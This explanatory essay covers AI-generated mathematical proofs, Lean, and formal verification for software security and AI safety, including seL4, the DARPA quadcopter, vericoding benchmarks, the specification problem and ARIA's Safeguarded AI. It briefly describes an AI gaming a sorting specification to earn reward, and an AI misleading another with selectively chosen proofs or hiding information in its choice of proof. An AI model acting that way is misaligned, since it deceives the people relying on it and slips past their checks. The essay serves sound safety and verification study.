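Marblestone mainly worried that people who no longer do the mechanical parts of proofs may never develop the intuition they need for the creative parts. But he thought people who program with AI may also learn abstract ideas faster, because the AI explains them along the way. His hunch was that the overall effect would be "super positive", but he did not know how many breakthroughs would follow, or how many of them people would care about.

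The proofs announced on 20 November differ greatly in how much people can learn from them. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three of them by how "digested" they were. First came a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Next was a new Navier–Stokes proof that, unlike OpenAI's, needed no outside force. Its strategy was clear, but its authors still had to write it up properly. The Riemann proof came last, and mathematicians know that its theorem is true well before they understand why. Tao expected digesting it to take some time, though he thought having a human author to ask would help.

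Marblestone's comparison with Go is least helpful here. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede asked in *After Math* (2026) whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. A Go program has done its job when it wins, but a proof that nobody can follow settles a question without giving mathematicians the methods and ideas they hope to use elsewhere.

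Lean also cannot show mathematicians where to look for those ideas. Its kernel would give a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same verdict as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result in the October release, according to Friedman, so AI can now produce papers much faster than people can read them. Lean can help weed out the false ones, but mathematicians still have to decide which of the others are worth their time.

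## Can machine-checked proofs make software and AI trustworthy?

Marblestone began his case for verified software by telling Patel that if AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, it could also prove very complicated facts about very complicated programs. Less than a year later, Alpöge and Claude met that condition.

The rest of the argument depends on how much mathematical proofs have in common with proofs about software. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay on defending infrastructure against hackers who use AI, describes mathematical proofs as deep, with few assumptions, and software security proofs as shallower but much wider, with many system-specific details and potentially many assumptions. An AI that can handle the Riemann hypothesis probably has the skill for most software security proofs, but somebody still has to choose the assumptions and decide what to prove.

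### What does a proof of security cover?

Marblestone's example was a computer whose memory has two parts, one that the user can access and one that they can't. Nothing that happens in the user's part should be able to affect the other part. Call the user's data u and the protected data s, and suppose that a program P takes both and produces new versions of both. His property is then:

```
for all u₁, u₂, s:   protected(P(u₁, s)) = protected(P(u₂, s))
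```

If the program runs twice with the same protected data but different user data, the protected data must come out the same. A hacker can then type anything at all without corrupting the protected part. The mirror image of this formula keeps secrets:

```
for all u, s₁, s₂:   user(P(u, s₁)) = user(P(u, s₂))
```

Here, changing the protected data never changes what the user can see.

The second formula is too strict for many real programs. A login page, for example, has to reveal whether a password is correct, which depends on secret data. A realistic specification would permit that answer and forbid other leaks, so someone has to decide which leaks are acceptable.

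The formula also leaves out time. Suppose the protected data is a number s, and the program counts from 1 to s and then writes 0 in the user's memory. The user ends up with 0 whatever s is, so the formula holds. But anyone who times the program can tell whether s is five or five billion. Security researchers call this a side channel, a leak through something like running time or power use. If the formula included running time in what the user can see, the proof for this program would fail, as it should. But proving a better program safe would require an accurate model of how long each instruction takes, which on a modern processor depends partly on what other programs have been doing.

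Hardware faults can violate the proof's assumption that memory keeps whatever the program writes to it. On some memory chips, an attacker can flip bits in one row by repeatedly accessing the neighbouring rows. The theorem about the program is still true, but the protected data has changed.

According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a proof rules out any mismatch between a program and its specification, so attackers are left with side channels and differences between the specification and the real world. That would still be a large gain. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data. A proof can rule out these bugs, but a language like Rust can also do so in most cases without a separate proof. Verification therefore adds the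 most for old code in unsafe languages and for properties that no compiler checks.

### What have people verified so far?

In his 2023 interview with Greenberg, Marblestone asked whether one could verify that an operating system is secure. Researchers had already done much of this for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory. seL4 guarantees isolation much like the kind Marblestone later described to Patel. This isolation also lets people verify the programs that run on seL4 one at a time, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Formal methods*. Trustworthy Systems, which pioneered seL4's verification, is now trying to extend the proofs to a full operating system, LionsOS.

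Marblestone's example of success was a quadcopter that a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, had made "provably secure". Some of the programme's teams developed and verified the software, while another attacked both the original and the secured vehicles. The attackers also had to keep the verification focused on realistic threats. This was sensible because you can't tell from a proof whether it guards against the wrong attack. DARPA is slightly more cautious than Marblestone. Its *Formal Methods Examples* describes these methods as eliminating "virtually all" exploitable vulnerabilities.

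Projects like these needed specialists, but AI is making their expertise much less scarce. Mike Dodds, who worked on industrial verification at the research company Galois, was astonished in September 2025 by how well Claude Code could prove theorems. Dodds (2025) wrote that for people in his field, it was like building Formula 1 engines all your life and "getting lapped by a Tesco's shopping trolley".

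A 2025 benchmark tested a harder task called vericoding, in which an AI receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. More than 6,000 of the problems were new. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) gives the success rates for off-the-shelf models:

| Language or tool | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Lean | 27% |
| Verus, which verifies Rust programs | 44% |
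| Dafny, a language designed for verification | 82% |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for most routine steps, while Lean has usually required more work from the author, which probably explains part of the gap. Adding a plain-English description of the task made little difference. When the program was already written and only had to be verified in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The Lean figure predates the long AI-written proofs of 2026 and is surely out of date.

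A more practical demonstration involved zlib, a widely used compression library. *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* reports that an AI agent converted zlib's C code into Lean and proved a theorem about the result, with little human guidance and no specialised model. The theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and then decompressing it gives back the original, at every compression level. But the theorem applies to the Lean version, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the C code.

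Attackers could also target the checking tools. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* describes using a leading AI model to look for flaws in several popular verification tools. The model found confirmed soundness bugs in Verus, Rocq, z3 and Kani, similar to the one in Lean's kernel, but none in ACL2. The essay proposes paying bounties for such bugs and tracking them in the same public system as other security flaws. Running several independent checkers, as the Lean community did with the Riemann proof, also helps.

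Marblestone told Patel that another couple of years of progress might "flip the tide" for formal verification, which he called almost a backwater. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted the same month that AI would make formal verification mainstream, according to Willison's *Prediction* (2025). One sign of this is *Formal methods and the future of programming*, which the trading firm Jane Street published in June 2026. It begins with the admission that its author had spent 25 years telling people the firm wasn't interested in formal methods.

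### Who decides what to prove?

When Patel asked why provable software had not already become common, Marblestone pointed to the specification problem. Mathematicians usually know which theorems they want to prove, but the engineers who wrote a power grid's software may never have written down exactly what it must and must not do.

Even a simple specification can go wrong. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. In Lean, the following program and proof would satisfy them:

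```
def sort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than one that comes after it. An empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so Lean accepts the proof. Some of the obvious repairs don't work either, as the input 3, 1, 3 shows:

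| What the specification requires | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | an empty list |
| It is in order and includes every number in the input | 1, 2, 3 |
| It is in order and has the same numbers as the input, ignoring repeats | 1, 3 |
| It is in order and has each number exactly as often as the input does | none |

A programmer would be unlikely to return an empty list by accident, but an AI in training might well do so, because a program that returns one earns the same reward as a real sorting program and is much easier to write. Getting specifications right matters more as AI gets better at satisfying them.

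The zlib theorem has a similar gap. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also does not cover how the decompressor handles corrupted or malicious files, which a security engineer would worry about most. Further theorems could cover such files, but someone has to think of them.

For older software, the information may not exist in any usable form. In a July 2025 article titled "Specifications Don't Exist", Dodds argued that most real systems are hard to specify "for very deep reasons". According to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, much of what people know about how a program should behave is scattered across old emails, bug reports and tweets. An AI that rewrites the program from its code alone will have no record that some odd behaviour is there because a customer depends on it.

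Marblestone said that Convergent was incubating a possible FRO on this problem. He saw it as partly a user interface problem, since people need help finding the right security properties and telling whether a formal specification means what they intended. The project may have become Oath Technologies, which Dodds founded, but this is unconfirmed. HCSS Conference's *About HCSS* describes Oath as a nonprofit FRO that works on "scaling oversight of advanced AIs", and the essay on funding says that Dodds is working on how to obtain and check specifications. But the conference's description doesn't mention Convergent, and Oath was missing from the list of ten FROs on Convergent Research's website in April 2026. Nor was it one of the two FROs that Convergent launched in Britain that month, which were Meridial and Echo Labs, according to ARIA (2026), the UK research agency that helped to set them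 up.

Some researchers think the specification problem is easier than it looks. *lf-lean*, a post by the verification company Theorem, suggests writing one specification for a whole class of tasks. For translation between programming languages, the specification could require the new program to always behave like the old one. An expert reviews the specification once, and it then applies to any codebase. This works well when the old program is correct, but a faithful translation would also preserve any mistakes in it.

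Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who replied to the funding essay, doubts that recovering old specifications will matter much in the long run. He imagines a nuclear power station whose control software dates from decades ago, when the engineers who understood it were still working. He would rather have AI redesign the whole station around a simpler goal, producing electricity safely, than try to reconstruct the requirements for a single component. If the proof covers the entire system, a mistake in the specification of an internal part will show up because the proof will fail.

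Chlipala is right that a proof that covers more of a system leaves fewer specifications to trust. However, "safely" is not much easier to define for a power station than for one of its components. Banks and hospitals also can't replace everything at once. According to the essay, many must keep old equipment working or get a regulator's approval for updates.

Another reply to the essay gives a more immediately useful example. A full specification for Linux would be hard to write, but it is easy to state that no program in a sandbox (a closed-off area for running untrusted code) can write to any file outside it. That rule alone would let a program read private files or send them over the internet, so the specification would need a few more clauses, but it would still be short enough for several people to check. For the next few years, proofs will probably improve security most at boundaries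 like this one, where people can say exactly what must never happen.

### Could a proof show that an AI is safe?

Marblestone also asked in 2023, "Can I verify that my AI system is actually a safe AI system?" A neural network is an exact mathematical function, so it is possible to prove theorems about it. But existing methods work poorly on large models, and nobody has defined "safe" precisely enough to state it as a theorem.

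One way round this is to check an AI's work instead of trusting the AI. *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), a summary of a talk at the University of Washington, uses the example of an AI that builds a secure VPN, a private connection over the internet. The AI can search for a design by any method, however opaque, and can make mistakes. A separate checker, which has to be predictable and correct, then accepts or rejects the result. Lean's kernel already checks mathematical proofs this way. But the approach depends on having a specification, and people have none for some of the things they want AI to do, such as giving medical advice.

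Patel suggested extending the idea to AI systems that work together. If billions of them could prove each step to one another, each could safely build on the others' results. Marblestone added that proofs might protect the systems from manipulation. A system receiving a message could check that the sender was not trying to exploit or "hack" it and was passing on only the information it needed.

Proofs would remove some kinds of manipulation, because flattery, urgency and claims of authority have no effect on a proof checker. But a true statement can still mislead. For example, an AI selling a used car could send the buyer's AI a proof that the car passed nine safety tests, and leave out that it failed a tenth, on the brakes. The buyer's AI could prevent this by choosing the statement itself and demanding a proof that the car passed every test on a standard list. It would then have to know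 what belongs on the list, which is the specification problem again. Lean also can't establish that anyone really tested the car, only what follows if the test records are accurate.

The sender could also hide information in its choice of proof, because most theorems have many. The receiver could avoid this by letting a simple checker read the proof and pass on only a yes or no. This would be safer, but the receiver couldn't learn anything else from the proof.

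### Safeguarded AI

The most ambitious plan Marblestone mentioned to Patel is Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Its original director was David Dalrymple, known as davidad. The design has three parts: a mathematical model of the world in which an AI will act, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that the AI's actions will stay within the specification if the world model is right.

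A hot-water tank is a simple example. In the world model, the water warms by 2 degrees a minute when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree a minute when it is off. The specification is that the water must never go above 80 degrees. An AI proposes a controller that turns the heater on only when the water is at 78 degrees or below. If the water is at 78 or below, another minute of heating takes it to 80 at most. If it is above 78, the heater is off and the water cools. So water that starts at or below 80 degrees never goes above 80, and nobody has to trust the AI that designed the controller.

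Now suppose the real heater warms the water by 3 degrees a minute. At 78 degrees the controller turns it on, and a minute later the water is at 81. The proof is still valid, but the world model was wrong. The sceptical talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes a chain from the properties people care about to the specification, the program and finally reality, with a substantial gap at each link. The tank has only one number to model, while a model of a hospital or an economy would have to include people.

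Engineers can allow for some of this uncertainty. If the model gives only a range for the heater, from 1 to 4 degrees a minute, a controller that waits until the water has cooled to 76 is safe for every value in that range, though the water will be cooler. The system can also compare its predictions with the thermometer readings and shut down when they do not match. Neither measure protects against a danger that the model omits, such as a faulty thermometer.

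It is also much easier to specify "never above 80 degrees" than "never harm anyone". *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay, compares the approach to the models that structural engineers use to estimate whether a bridge will hold. Safeguarded AI would go well beyond these models by proving that a system meets a formal definition of safety. In a reply to the essay, an advocate of provable safety argued that designers should build systems whose safety they can verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. This is a good answer for a tank or a power grid, but a weaker one for general-purpose AI, which companies already sell for tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

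Marblestone was interested mainly in the world model. Today's AI systems store what they know about the world in a neural network that people can't easily read. He suggested that if AI became extremely good at proving things, it might be practical to write that knowledge as explicit equations instead, however complicated. He called this "an interesting vision" and said he didn't know whether it would happen in the next ten years.

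In May 2026 ARIA refocused the programme on better tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and on using them for cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It described the change as a response to the rapid advance of AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, AI agents can now write more code in an hour than a team of programmers once produced in months, and people have not kept up with checking it. The agency still hopes that verified AI will eventually help to run critical infrastructure. But the programme, which set out to provide guarantees about AI's actions in the physical world, is for now working mostly on Marblestone's more modest goal of secure software. In its latest call for proposals, which closed on 1 July, ARIA asked for the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams could verify today.
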